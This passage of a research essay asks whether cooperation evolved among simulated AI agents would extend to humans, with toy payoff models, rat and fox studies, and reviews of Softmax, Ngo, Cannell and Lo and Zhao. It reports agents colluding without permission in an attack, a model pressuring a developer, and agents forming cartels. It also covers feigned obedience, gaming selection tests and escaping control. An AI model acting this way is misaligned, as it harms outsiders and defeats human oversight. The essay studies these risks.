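The experiment should also use several base models, separately and in mixed populations. If results differ between models, as they did for Claude and GPT-4o, they depend on more than the rules of selection. Similar results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the models learned from much of the same human writing.

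To show that cooperation can arise, the experimenter should start with only selfish agents and let their prompts mutate. The experimenter should also run a neutral version, with the same mutations but random survival. If cooperation reaches 80 per cent under selection and 75 per cent in the neutral version, mutation probably caused most of the increase. If the neutral version reaches only 20 per cent, selection probably caused most of it.

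The strongest control is to use agents that have learned nothing from people, as in the apple-collecting experiments by Wang and colleagues. *The Reciprocity Gradient* applies this idea to gossip, testing whether networks can discover reputation-based cooperation for themselves. The networks start with random settings, gossip by sending a single number with no agreed meaning, and learn only from their payoffs in the donation game. If such agents cooperate under the same rules as language models, human writing is not necessary for the result. If they fail, the rules may not favour cooperation, or the networks may be too weak to learn it. The experimenter can check whether they are too weak by giving them a task of similar difficulty that involves no other agents.

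## Testing whether evolved cooperation covers humans

Agents might come to care about one another without learning from human writing, keep caring under competition, and still treat humans badly. Unlike the agents' usual partners, humans would be a different kind of being, may be too weak to repay help or punish harm, and would have been absent from the world in which the agents evolved. Removing one of these differences can leave the others in place. For example, an agent that has worked with people for years is used to them, but it may still abandon them once they stop being useful.

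### Whether agents would treat humans as their own kind

Parochial cooperation is cooperation limited to partners that an agent recognises as kin, allies or its own type. The kin-focused families in Zhou and colleagues' prehistoric world cooperated this way. Selection can favour it because agents lose points when they help outsiders who give nothing back. If one meeting in ten is with such an outsider and helping them loses one point, an agent that helps everybody averages 0.1 points less per meeting than a parochial agent.

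Parochial cooperation can also evolve together with hostility. The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles (2007) simulated agents that could inherit generosity towards their own group, hostility towards other groups, or both. Neither trait did well alone, but the two could spread together because groups with many agents who had both traits won more fights. Generosity within a group can therefore evolve partly because it helps the group harm outsiders.

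The Bayesian Reciprocator values only partners that seem to follow its own rule, whatever their ancestry. It might count a person who returned help and withheld it from cheats as its own type. But it would mistake a person who kept helping after it had refused for an altruist, and would judge a person too poor to help as selfish if it didn't know about the poverty. In the earlier example, either mistake lowers the agent's belief that its partner is a reciprocator to about 5 per cent. It would then give up 1 point only if the person gained more than about 20.

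Experiments on rats suggest that experience can change which partners an animal helps. Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason (2011) put a rat in an arena with its cagemate, which was trapped in a narrow tube that only the free rat could open. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the tube, while few rats opened tubes that were empty or held a toy. When a second tube held chocolate chips, the free rats typically opened both tubes and left some of the chocolate for the other rat.

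In 2014, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that albino rats also freed strangers of their own strain, but not strangers of a black-hooded strain. After living with one black-hooded rat for two weeks, they freed black-hooded strangers too. Albino rats raised from birth among black-hooded rats helped black-hooded strangers but not albino ones, so the strain they had lived with mattered more than their own.

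Rats that had lived with a single member of an unfamiliar strain also helped others of that strain, so agents that spent time with a few people might come to help people in general. But the rats did not help the unfamiliar strain until they had lived with one of its members, and the fostered rats did not help their own strain. The two strains also belong to one species and express distress in much the same way, whereas humans and simulated agents may have no signals in common. The result therefore suggests that an experimenter could extend agents' concern deliberately, but that it would not reach humans by itself.

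The rats' motive is also uncertain. Alan Silberberg and colleagues (2014) argued that the free rats might simply want company. In a later experiment by Ben-Ami Bartal's group, rats that had received an anti-anxiety drug seldom freed a trapped companion but still opened a tube to get chocolate, which suggests that rats free companions partly because they are distressed themselves.

### What happens when humans can no longer repay

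Suppose an agent and a human play the repeated donation game, with b = 3, c = 1 and a 90 per cent chance of another round after each one. The human plays tit-for-tat. The agent earns an average of 20 points per match if it always helps and 3 if it always refuses, so a self-interested agent that looks ahead will help.

Now suppose the agent learns to make everything the human used to supply. The human's help no longer benefits it, and it loses 1 point in each further round of helping. The table shows what a round of helping is worth to the agent, by its own objective, compared with a round in which neither helps.

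| Agent | Human helps in return | Human can no longer help |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested (λ = 0) | 2 | −1 |
| Caring (λ = 0.5) | 3 | 0.5 |

The self-interested agent has lost its only reason to help. The caring agent keeps helping because its λ is above one third.

A self-interested agent would stop helping the human even before the human became useless to it. Let v be what the human's help is worth to the agent in each round. Helping a tit-for-tat partner is better than always refusing only if (v − 1)/(1 − w) > v, or v > 1/w. With w = 0.9, v must be above about 1.11. If v is 1.05, the agent gains 0.05 points per round from mutual help, or 0.5 over an average match, but it can get 1.05 points by accepting the human's help once and giving nothing.

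The threat of punishment weakens in a similar way. If people can take 4 points from an agent that refuses to help, but notice only one refusal in five, the agent loses 0.8 points per refusal on average, which is less than the 1 point it gives up by helping.

ozb, whose forum post proposed raising AI in a simulated society, hoped that agents would respect weaker beings because they might someday meet stronger ones. This could work even if such a meeting is unlikely. If a stronger being would take 50 points from any agent that had neglected humans, a 3 per cent chance of meeting one is enough to justify giving up 1 point. But the stronger being would have to find out what the agent had done and object to it. An agent with good evidence that nothing stronger exists would have no such reason to help.

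A gap in power can make concern either more or less effective. Suppose humans live on land that is worth 3 points to them but would be worth 6 to a highly capable agent. The agent will leave them the land only if its λ is above 2, meaning it cares about them more than twice as much as about itself. But if the same agent can give up 1 point to make a medicine worth 300 points to them, it will do so with a λ of just over 1/300. An agent with modest concern for people might therefore cure their diseases but still take their land.

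People's treatment of animals shows a similar mixture. Many countries have laws against cruelty to animals that could never repay or punish anybody, so reciprocity with the animals can't explain these laws. Yet people also kill animals for food and clear the forests animals live in. So concern can extend beyond useful partners, but it may be too weak to prevent harm when people have much to gain.

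### Partners that selection never met

In a world with only one kind of agent, "help everyone in need" and "help agents like me" lead to identical behaviour. Selection therefore can't directly favour either rule, and the experimenter can't tell which one the agents follow until they meet a different kind of partner. Helping everyone has a small advantage if telling partners apart requires extra memory, which offers some hope that the agents would help humans too.

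But the agents might have evolved a third rule. Suppose hungry agents flash red, and the others have evolved to feed anything that flashes red, including a warning light. A hungry person in the same world doesn't flash, so the agents let the person starve, even though they aren't hostile to people.

The agents' first response may not last, either. If they continue to evolve after humans arrive, those that learn to exclude unprofitable partners gain the 0.1 points per meeting from the earlier example. An experimenter who sees agents welcome newcomers should therefore keep the simulation running to check whether the agents' descendants do the same.

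### Whether human kindness depended on an unusual history

These gaps would matter less if most intelligent social beings eventually became kind to outsiders. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that we shouldn't expect this, because human kindness depended too much on accidents of history. Like Kulveit, they think empathy arose because our ancestors used their own brains to predict one another. An AI has no toes or pain nerves, so it can't work out that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own.

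They also suggest that friendship comes from our ancestors' need for allies, and romantic love from their mating patterns. In humans, these feelings and family love blurred into general goodwill. Yudkowsky and Soares think this happened because our ancestors needed to cooperate before they were clever enough to work out whom to help. Aliens that were better at mathematics when they began living in large groups might have evolved precise instincts about relatedness instead. Such an alien might value one individual at 50 per cent and another at 12.5 per cent. With b = 3 and c = 1, it would help the first, ignore the second and have no reason to help a human.

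Eusocial insects, such as ants, live in colonies where most members raise the queen's offspring instead of their own. Colony members are far more closely related than the members of a human organisation of similar size. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an old science fiction speculation that intelligent aliens with such families would not need the general sense of alliance that benefited our ancestors. Hamilton's rule makes this plausible. If an ant queen has mated with only one male, her daughters have a relatedness of three quarters, above the one third that cooperation requires in the running example, so they can cooperate closely without any regard for strangers.

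Simulated agents can be even more closely related than ants. If each new generation consists of slightly altered copies of a few winners, neighbours' relatedness, r, may be close to 1. A peaceful simulated society may therefore resemble an ant colony more than a human town, and may give no more reason than the colony does to expect kindness to outsiders.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that culture made human kindness even more dependent on history. They credit Christian universalism, the belief that all souls are equal before God, with helping to end slavery. They doubt that raising an AI like a child would have similar effects, because culture acts on the particular brains people have. They would be saddened but not shocked to learn that only 1 per cent of alien species cared about beings like us, and they think such care is much less likely to appear spontaneously in an AI trained on artificial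 problems and human text.

Their account of prehistory is a guess, as they acknowledge, and one history can't show how often others would end the same way. The idea of impartial concern has also appeared more than once. The Chinese philosopher Mozi argued for it more than four centuries before Christianity, although his school later died out. And the supplement is mainly about AI trained by current methods, while the proposal here is to evolve agents in a society, where they would face some of the pressures our ancestors did.

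Their point about similar brains still applies to evolved agents, perhaps more strongly. Agents that share a design could use themselves as models of one another and so share one another's distress, but they would have to model humans in some other way. So empathy among the agents would be poor evidence that they empathised with people.

### Whether other minds would reach the same values

In *Against Coercion*, the philosopher Sekatskaya (2026) is more hopeful. She suggests that intelligent social beings might independently arrive at similar norms, because these norms help them cooperate and survive. This would resemble the convergent evolution of sharks and dolphins, which developed similar shapes because both had to move through water. Her example is a rule against killing members of one's own group, since groups without one tend to die out. She thinks AI systems could inherit human-friendly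 values from earlier systems, or adopt them because it is rational to do so, as long as cooperation in their society remains mutually beneficial.

Convergence is a better argument that agents will treat one another well than that they will treat humans well. An army strictly forbids killing its own soldiers but still kills the enemy's. And if humans can no longer offer anything, cooperating with them no longer meets the condition of mutual benefit.

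Sekatskaya also considers what a very capable AI would do if it could delete its concern for humans. She imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make people stop caring about babies. People who care about babies would refuse the pill, even if they were offered a reward and would suffer no consequences for taking it. An AI that truly identified with its concern for humans might refuse to delete it for the same reason. She thinks this would also require humans to recognise AI systems as free agents with legal rights, because systems under threat would only pretend to share human values.

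The pill argument gives a good reason to expect that an agent that already cares about humans will keep caring, but it doesn't explain how that care would arise. It also considers only one agent at a time. Suppose one in a thousand agents in a large population takes the pill, and those agents and their descendants leave 5 per cent more copies per generation than the others. Their descendants will make up half the population after about 142 generations, even if every other agent refuses the pill.

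If moral truths are objective, AI systems might discover them as they might discover a mathematical theorem, without evolving among other agents. Sekatskaya takes this possibility seriously but points out that recognising an obligation doesn't force anyone to act on it. For example, a swindler may know that stealing is wrong and still steal.

According to the theory of morality as cooperation, people call behaviour good if it has helped their society cooperate and bad if it has got in the way. This would explain why they condemn theft but don't moralise about chocolate and vanilla. If the theory is right, agents facing the same problems of cooperation might work out much of human morality for themselves. A forum writer who defends this theory also lists seven ways in which it could fail:

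1. A single AI with no equals would have no group to cooperate with.
2. The group could split into hostile tribes, with AI systems in one and humans in another.
3. Some agents could become strong enough to dominate the others by force.
4. The government that keeps the peace could become too strong for its citizens to control, or too weak to restrain them.
5. Agents could become self-sufficient and no longer need to cooperate.
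6. Agents could cooperate only out of self-interest, as psychopaths do.
7. Agents could leave humans outside their "moral sphere", the set of beings they consider worthy of moral concern.

The writer thinks experiments could address the first six but describes the seventh as unsolved. The writer also admits having no argument from first principles for making the moral sphere as large as possible. This is a serious weakness, because the theory explains how members of a group should treat one another but not who belongs to the group. Many societies have extended rights to people they once enslaved. But European settlers in the Americas, who were far more powerful than indigenous people and had little interest in trading with them, often treated them with great brutality.

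### Agents that worked together against outsiders

AI agents have already cooperated with one another in ways that harmed people outside their group. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation discusses several cases in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026). In one, agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated without permission in an attack on another company, Hugging Face. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were, and Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission, and the model pressured an outside software developer.

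These agents were language models trained by companies, so their behaviour can't show how evolved agents would treat people. The OpenAI test was also unusual because OpenAI had switched off its monitoring and used models that were less likely to refuse such tasks. Anderson adds that the agents probably found the others only after they had begun looking for ways to cheat. But the incident shows that agents can cooperate well with one another while ignoring the interests of people outside the group. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under the direction of other agents made them more willing to defer to one another, in which case training in cooperation contributed to the harm.

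Agents can also behave worse in teams than alone. Anthropic (2026) reports that teams of agents, each trained to behave well, found more effective but less ethical solutions than single agents did. In a simulated business contest that Anderson describes, Claude agents refused to pay refunds and formed illegal cartels, cooperating with each other at their customers' expense. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents, and it disappeared in a later model made without that training.

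Concern among agents can even make harm to outsiders more likely. Suppose two agents can each gain 2 points by acting together to take 6 points from a human, and neither can do it alone. An agent that cares about nobody else will take part. If it cares about the human but not about its partner, it will refuse when 6λ > 2, which requires a λ above one third towards the human. If it also has a λ of 0.5 towards its partner, the partner's gain is worth 1 more point to it, so it will refuse only if its λ towards the human is above one half. This threshold rises as the agent cares more about its partner.

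### Softmax and organic alignment

Softmax, a company founded by Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin, is trying to turn the fifth step into a science. Shear previously ran the video-streaming company Twitch and was briefly interim head of OpenAI. Softmax's central claim, stated in its *Who we are*, is that agents that can stay aligned with one another will also stay aligned with humans. According to a16z's *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares*, Shear wants to teach AI systems to genuinely care about humans instead of trying to control the systems.

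Softmax calls its approach organic alignment. *Align to flourish* explains that individuals that depend on one another come to share a larger goal, the flourishing of their group, much as the cells of a body do. Softmax argues that controlling an AI works only while the rules, or the people in charge, are right, and that the cleverer an AI is, the more likely its instructions are to be worse than those it could have worked out itself. The company hopes that organic alignment will improve as agents become more intelligent, because they will be better at learning their role in the group.

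Softmax plans to begin with small groups of reinforcement learners in simple game-like worlds. A well-aligned group would then act as a single larger agent and learn to align with other groups. The company would repeat this at larger and larger scales until the agents could align with humans.

The biological examples are weak evidence that cooperation evolved among AI agents would extend to humans. In *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup focused on organic alignment*, Shear suggests that the same principles govern ant colonies, human teams and the cells in a body. But a body's cells are genetically almost identical, and ants in a colony are usually close relatives, so kin selection can explain their cooperation. Bodies also have immune systems that attack foreign cells. Human teams are a better model for relations between people and AI, but a team may drop a member who stops contributing.

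Critics of Softmax have objected that its agents are equals. Agents of similar ability can restrain one another and need one another, so their cooperation is little evidence of how they would treat much weaker partners. This objection is strong because Softmax's own account of organic alignment relies on mutual dependence, which would disappear if AI systems no longer needed people. One critic also rejects Shear's comparison of misaligned agents to cancer, arguing that a tumour never becomes more capable than the body it came from. Softmax also plans to introduce humans last, when the agents are most capable and mistakes would be most dangerous.

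A reader of the forum post *Alignment first, intelligence later* raised the related worry that organically aligned AI systems might come to see humans as parasites on the greater whole. The reader had found nothing by Softmax that addressed this.

Softmax has since brought people into its games. *Train, eval, test, repeat* describes leagues in which people and their coding agents compete and cooperate with others. This should make humans less novel to the agents, but it doesn't address the gap in power, because the people in these games help their agents improve. Softmax could study that gap now by adding a weak newcomer to its small worlds that is useless to everyone else.

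### A test with weaker strangers

A good test would use four kinds of partner, so the experimenter can tell whether agents respond to similarity or to the chance of repayment. The table shows what three simple types of agent should do if the benefit is large enough for the caring type to help.

| Partner | Agent that helps only its own kind | Agent that helps only those who can repay | Agent that cares about anyone |
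|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind, can repay | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Same kind, cannot repay | Helps | Refuses | Helps |
| Different kind, can repay | Refuses | Helps | Helps |
| Different kind, cannot repay | Refuses | Refuses | Helps |

The bottom row is closest to the position humans might be in. Partners of a different kind should have bodies, distress signals and ways of making decisions that the agents have never encountered. They must also be unable to punish anyone, and, as in the earlier tests for concern, no other agent should learn how they were treated.

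An agent might fail to help a newcomer because it doesn't understand what the newcomer needs. To check this, the experimenter can reward a separate copy of the same agent for helping newcomers. If the copy quickly learns to help, the original probably had the ability but not the motive. If the copy fails even when helping is rewarded, the test was too difficult to measure concern.

To study novelty, the experimenter can use the design of the rat experiments. Some agents would live with a newcomer before the test, and the others would not. Both groups would then meet strangers of the newcomer's kind and strangers of a second unfamiliar kind. If living with the newcomer makes agents help its kind but not the second kind, they are learning to accept one kind at a time. Agents that had learned to accept simulated humans might then still reject real humans who differed from the simulation.

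The experimenter should also let some newcomers begin as useful partners and then lose their ability to help. Agents that care only about repayment should stop helping soon after they notice, while caring agents should continue. The tests should also include chances to harm the newcomer, because people may need powerful agents to leave them alone more than they need their help. At least one chance to do harm should require two agents to act together, since an agent that would never rob a stranger for itself might do so to benefit a friend.

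A number describes the results better than a pass or a fail. For example, an agent might give up 1 point when its own kind gains more than 2, but only when a newcomer gains more than 10. It then behaves as if λ were 0.5 for its own kind and 0.1 for newcomers, which means that a fifth of its concern has carried over.

A newcomer that is weak inside the simulation is still backed by a powerful experimenter outside it. An agent clever enough to suspect this might treat the newcomer well to avoid being switched off. Simple agents are unlikely to suspect it, so their behaviour is easier to interpret, but they are also the least like the AI systems people worry about.

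The experimenter should evolve many separate populations, because the agents within one population share ancestors and may all treat newcomers well for the same accidental reason. If 20 independent populations all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. About 300 populations would have to pass, with no failures, to bring that limit below 1 per cent.

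## Selecting for concern towards humans on purpose

Agents that evolve concern for each other may never extend it to humans on their own. An experimenter who wants agents to care about people may have to select for it, by letting the agents that treat people better leave more copies. Animal breeders have long done something similar.

### What fox breeders achieved

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Siberia, starting with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. Every month until a pup was six or seven months old, an experimenter offered it food and tried to stroke it. Only the friendliest foxes bred, about 5 per cent of the males and 20 per cent of the females. The team did not train the foxes and kept their contact with people short, so that any change would come mainly from inheritance. Belyaev's colleague Lyudmila Trut reported in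 1999 that 18 per cent of pups in the tenth generation whined for people's attention and licked them as dogs do. The share rose to 35 per cent by the twentieth generation and 70 to 80 per cent after 30 to 35 generations.

The tame foxes also understood people better. Brian Hare and colleagues (2005) found that tame fox pups could follow a person's pointing to hidden food about as well as dog puppies, and better than ordinary farm foxes. Nobody had selected for this skill. Friendliness came before understanding, which is the reverse of the order in the five-step argument.

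Kathryn Lord and colleagues (2019) objected that the foxes were never wild. The foxes' ancestors came from fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where breeders had been selecting foxes since the late nineteenth century, and some were already friendly or spotted before Belyaev began. The objection is strongest against the popular claim that selection for tameness alone gave the foxes floppy ears and spotted coats. It is weaker against the result about behaviour, because friendly pups kept becoming more common under Belyaev's selection. But taming a wild animal would probably take longer than his figures suggest.

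Breeding also changes only the traits the test detects, and Belyaev's test measured friendliness, not whether a fox would go hungry to help a person. Suppose an experimenter scores agents on how well they treat people and breeds from the top 10 per cent. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chosen agents will average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If the score has a correlation of 0.4 with real concern and 0.8 with skill at pleasing testers, they will average about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean in concern and 1.4 in skill at pleasing testers. If both traits are equally heritable, selection will increase that skill twice as fast as concern.

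A capable AI might work out what the test is for, which a fox can't do. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich agree that a selfish agent that knew the criteria would try to get around them. But they reply that this objection assumes the agent is already selfish, which is what the argument from selection has to explain. Their reply fails if agents develop selfish drives before anyone selects them for how they treat people, as Richard Ngo expects of agents trained in a shared world.

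### Rewarding obedience during training

In *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo compares such training with human evolution. Our ancestors acquired general skills and motives over a very long time, and a modern person needs only a few more years of learning to do a particular job. Ngo expects agents trained in a rich multi-agent world to develop the same way. Gathering resources and building coalitions would help them in almost any situation, so they would probably come to want both as ends in themselves.

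A little further training for a real job is unlikely to remove these drives. Ngo imagines an agent that has to learn not to hoard resources when it becomes a company's chief executive. It could give up a drive that training had reinforced for a long time, or it could realise that pretending to obey will eventually get it more resources. He thinks pretending is more likely because it requires only one extra inference.

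Ngo therefore proposes using the long first phase to teach agents to obey the spirit of instructions, not just their wording. Humans, or characters representing them, would give instructions inside the simulated world, with large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. The instructions should often go against what the agents already want. Some could ask for things that people would hate in reality, so that agents learn to put the instruction above everything else. Ngo chose obedience because he hopes it will generalise unusually easily.

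Unwelcome instructions help training select against agents that ignore humans, but not against agents that obey only to collect the rewards. If 90 per cent of instructions tell agents to gather resources, an agent that ignores humans and gathers resources anyway will seem to obey 90 per cent of the time. If half the instructions go against gathering resources, it will seem to obey only half the time, which makes it easy to distinguish from an obedient agent. But an agent that obeys only to collect the rewards will obey every time in both cases.

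Readers of the post raised this problem too. One pointed out that selection might favour agents that obey because they know disobedient agents die, and these would lose their reason to obey once they left the simulation. Another argued that agents that already wanted survival and resources would learn that obeying helps them get both. Ngo hoped timing would make a difference, since instructions from humans could begin 20 per cent of the way through, while training for a real job might not begin until 99 per cent of the way through, when an agent's motives have settled. He agreed that the concern remained.

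Agents might also become too strict about whom they obey. If they obey any voice from the sky, one of them can trick the others by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". As the first reader noted, selection would then favour agents that obey only instructions in the exact form humans use, and these agents might ignore a person who phrased a request differently.

Ngo later suggested a way to train obedience with few humans involved. A planner receives detailed instructions for a task it can't do alone. A worker gets the same reward as the planner but sees only the planner's short commands. The planner's goal changes partway through each task, and every worker serves many planners, so a worker does best if it keeps following its current planner's commands. This would be much cheaper than employing people. But the workers would learn to obey artificial agents, and Ngo warned that their obedience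 might not extend to humans, who are very different. He recommended including humans in at least a small part of the training.

Even if obedience did carry over, it would not be concern, because a perfectly obedient agent would help a swindler rob an old woman if the swindler gave the orders.

### Penalties for killing those who cannot be copied

The forum proposal by ozb originally treated all agents alike. In the amended version, some agents are "copyable", meaning they come back after they die. Every agent loses points when a non-copyable agent comes to harm. The non-copyable agents stand for humans, who have only one life, whereas an operator can restore an AI system from a copy. In a later comment, ozb said that the penalty was only for killing and that the society's general bias towards cooperation should prevent lesser harms.

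Penalising every agent for a killing works for reinforcement learners but can favour the killer under selection. Suppose ten agents have 10 points each. One gains 2 points by killing a non-copyable agent, and all ten are penalised 3 points each. A reinforcement learner would avoid killing, because it would end up 1 point worse off. Under selection, the killer now has 9 points and the others have 7, so its expected share of the next generation rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent. The experimenter could penalise only the killer, but then agents would gain by killing in ways that the program can't trace to them.

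The penalty also gives agents no reason to help anyone. They could avoid it by locking up non-copyable agents, or by making sure few are born. If people ever learn to copy their own minds, an agent that protects only those who can't be copied may no longer protect people.

To discourage prejudice, ozb would also give agents superficial traits unrelated to their behaviour. Another idea is to have agents reborn without knowing how intelligent they will be in their next life. An agent with a one in four chance of being weak would then favour a rule that takes 1 point from each strong agent if it gives each weak agent more than 3 points. But a powerful AI in the real world would have good reason to think it won't be reborn weak.

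Another suggestion is to train only a "conscience" in the simulated society and let it set the goals of a separate "brain", which could be more intelligent. This would keep the agent's values fixed while its knowledge grew. But the conscience relies on the brain for information, so a brain with its own motives could mislead it.

### Copying the brain's altruism

Jake Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) proposes copying the mechanism behind human altruism instead of relying on selection to produce it again. LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", where empowerment is roughly the ability to influence one's own future.

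Cannell thinks that any intelligent agent raised among others will learn what they want, because it has to predict them. Connecting this knowledge to the agent's own goals is the hard part, since nobody can say in advance where in a large network the knowledge will end up. He suspects that brains solve this with simple inborn circuits that respond to rough signs of whatever the animal should care about. When a more accurate, learned circuit keeps firing at the same time as the inborn one, the brain links the two. The link can go wrong if early life is unusual, as when a newly hatched gosling sees a person first and follows the person instead of a goose.

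An artificial agent would develop in four stages:

1. It starts out selfish and seeks empowerment, which makes it explore and learn.
2. It learns to predict other agents, including what they want.
3. A ready-made circuit, which researchers have taken from an earlier agent, helps to find where the new agent stores this knowledge.
4. The agent's own goals gradually change to fulfilling or empowering others.

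Byrnes had argued that lasting kindness needs an innate drive, and this design would supply one.

Cannell would test such designs in "simboxes", sealed simulations in which the agents don't know that anyone is watching. The agents would grow up in worlds with magic instead of technology, so they would have no concept of a computer. People outside would judge how the agents treated one another and could inspect their thoughts, but the agents would never learn the verdicts, so they couldn't adapt their behavior to please the judges. Cannell also wants to avoid worlds whose religions promise a reward after death, because believers might behave well only to earn it.

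In one final test, an agent that has won great power must choose between giving up its own life to bring all the others back and leaving them dead so that it can rule forever. The choice is dramatic, but an agent needs little concern for others to pass. Suppose there are 1,000 others, and ruling is worth ten times as much to the winner as being alive again is to each of them. The winner will save them if its λ is above 0.01.

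Bayesian Investor's *Blog post review* finds the sealed tests promising but raises several doubts. A small village may be enough to reveal a psychopath, but not to show how an agent treats outsiders. An agent raised in a world with few resources might be less ambitious than it would be in ours. Evolution had perhaps half a billion years to find the inborn nudges behind altruism, so finding them by trial and error could take an enormous number of simulations. And an agent that copies human altruism may also copy the human habit of showing off virtue, which is hard to tell from real altruism.

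A reader of the review added that the test needs humanlike companions for the agent, which nobody knew how to make. Language models could now fill this role, and Cannell suggested that the simplest simbox would be a text game run by a language model. But the models' training data is full of text about computers and simulations, so they could easily reveal to the agent that it is in a simulation.

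Empowering people can also differ from giving them what they want. An agent that tries to maximise a retired teacher's options might push her to earn more money when she only wants to look after her garden.

### The computation that selection would need

The amount of computation required is a good reason not to rerun evolution. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that evolution had involved about 10⁴¹ operations. She multiplied the time since the first neurons appeared, about 10¹⁶ seconds, by the computation in all the nervous systems alive at any moment, about 10²⁵ operations per second. The largest AI training run for which the research group Epoch AI has published an estimate used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Her estimate for evolution is about 200 trillion times as much. If the largest training run grew fourfold every year, it would reach 10⁴¹ operations in about 24 years.

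Cotra's figure covers only nervous systems, and a simulation would also have to compute the world around them. But a designed search might need far less computation. Much of the computation in evolution happened in tiny animals such as worms, and evolution wasn't directed at producing intelligence, let alone kindness to people. An experimenter can start with agents that already learn, put them directly into the relevant situations, and stop a failed test early.

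Belyaev likewise started with foxes that already existed, and his programme bred about 45,000 of them in its first forty years. If testing one agent took 10²⁰ operations, 45,000 tests would take 4.5 × 10²⁴, or about 1 per cent of the operations used in the largest training run on Epoch's list. The figure of 10²⁰ is only an illustration, and a test involving a large society could take much more. Nobody knows how many tests it would take to produce concern, or whether a test can measure concern well enough for selection to work.

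### Selection by the market

Companies already select AI systems outside the laboratory when they copy and improve the ones that sell and drop the ones that don't. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that this process meets the three conditions for natural selection: systems vary, new versions resemble older ones, and some spread more than others. He expects competition between companies and between armies to favour selfish systems, meaning ones that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, an AI system that only avoids getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it. Systems that are hard to switch off also tend to last longer.

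Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same three conditions and has produced many gentle animals. They accept that blind selection tends to produce selfishness, but argue that people decide which AI systems to release and can choose obedient ones. Competition has also made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich don't claim that a domesticated system must be safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI.

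The airline example works because an unsafe plane kills the airline's own customers. A company that uses AI may profit from harming other people. Suppose one system obeys the law and earns the company 10 points, while another breaks the law and earns it 12 but takes 5 from outsiders. If regulators catch one breach in five, the fine must be more than 10 points to make the law-abiding system more profitable on average. Boudry and Friederich's argument therefore depends heavily on regulation and liability laws that make companies pay for the harm they cause to others.

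Both sides agree that it would be dangerous for humans to lose control of which systems get copied. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", as when a farm animal escapes and chooses its own mates. They expect such systems to become selfish if blind selection then takes over. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, calls selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as well as in nature.

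### A model of humans and AI evolving together

Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticised Hendrycks for offering verbal arguments where a formal model would have been more useful. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models when selection favours AI systems that help humans.

In the model, AI systems belong to lineages whose members inherit the same tendencies. In each training cycle, a system either uses all its resources to copy itself or uses a share c of them to help humans. Lo and Zhao call helping "aligned" whatever the reason for it, so the model has nothing like λ. Each cycle also has a chance p of a failure that hits every member of a lineage at once. Humans can then restore systems, and they correctly favour the helpful ones with probability s.

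Helping humans therefore works like insurance. If humans never misjudge a system and a lineage can't repair itself, a lineage that never helps dies out at the first failure. A lineage that always helps survives failures but may grow slowly between them. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has a share p/c of its systems help, or all of them if p is larger than c. With a 2 per cent chance of failure (p) and a 10 per cent cost of helping (c), the share is 20 per cent. The share falls when humans sometimes misjudge systems or a lineage can repair itself, as these values calculated from Lo and Zhao's formula show.

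| How often humans judge correctly | Lineage's repair capacity as a share of humans' | Share of systems that help |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 0% | 15% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |

At these values, help disappears once a lineage's repair capacity reaches about a fifth of humans', even if humans judge perfectly. If humans restore systems at random, selection favours giving no help, even when help makes humans better able to support AI, because every lineage gets that benefit.

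Rewards in normal times can achieve more than rescue after failures. Selection favours help from every system when (2s − 1)B is at least c, where s is how often human judgement is right, B is the reward, and c is the loss from helping, with B and c measured as shares of the copies a system could otherwise make. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of human judgement in place of relatedness. If humans are right 95 per cent of the time and helping reduces a system's copies by 10 per cent, a reward of about 11 per cent is enough.

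Success can undermine this arrangement. A lineage may invest in repairing itself, and once self-repair protects it with fewer resources than helping does, selection favours lineages that stop helping altogether. A growing AI population can also spread human assistance too thinly. Judging AI systems takes effort, but people who make no effort can share the benefits, so the model predicts that careful judges may die out. This prediction is less convincing because the model treats careful judgement as an inherited human trait, whereas a government could use taxes to pay inspectors.

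Selection may also favour some help but not enough for humans to survive. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations in which AI could repair itself. At least 32 per cent of AI systems eventually had to help humans for the human population to keep growing. The simulations all started below this level and differed only in when failures happened. Humans reached safety within ten human generations in 52 per cent of them. Early failures could save humans by slowing the growth of AI. In the model, AI that could not repair itself at all could not drive humans to extinction, because its own numbers would collapse without them.

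Direct control over copying brings a different problem, because the penalty for seeming unhelpful can be too small or too large. Suppose humans restrict the copying of systems they judge to be unhelpful, and they are wrong 10 per cent of the time. Helping reduces a system's copies by 10 per cent, pretending to help by 15 per cent and escaping human control by 20 per cent. Systems that really help do best only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of a penalised system's copies. Below that range, systems do better by ignoring humans, and above it they do better by pretending, because the penalty sometimes falls on honest helpers by mistake.

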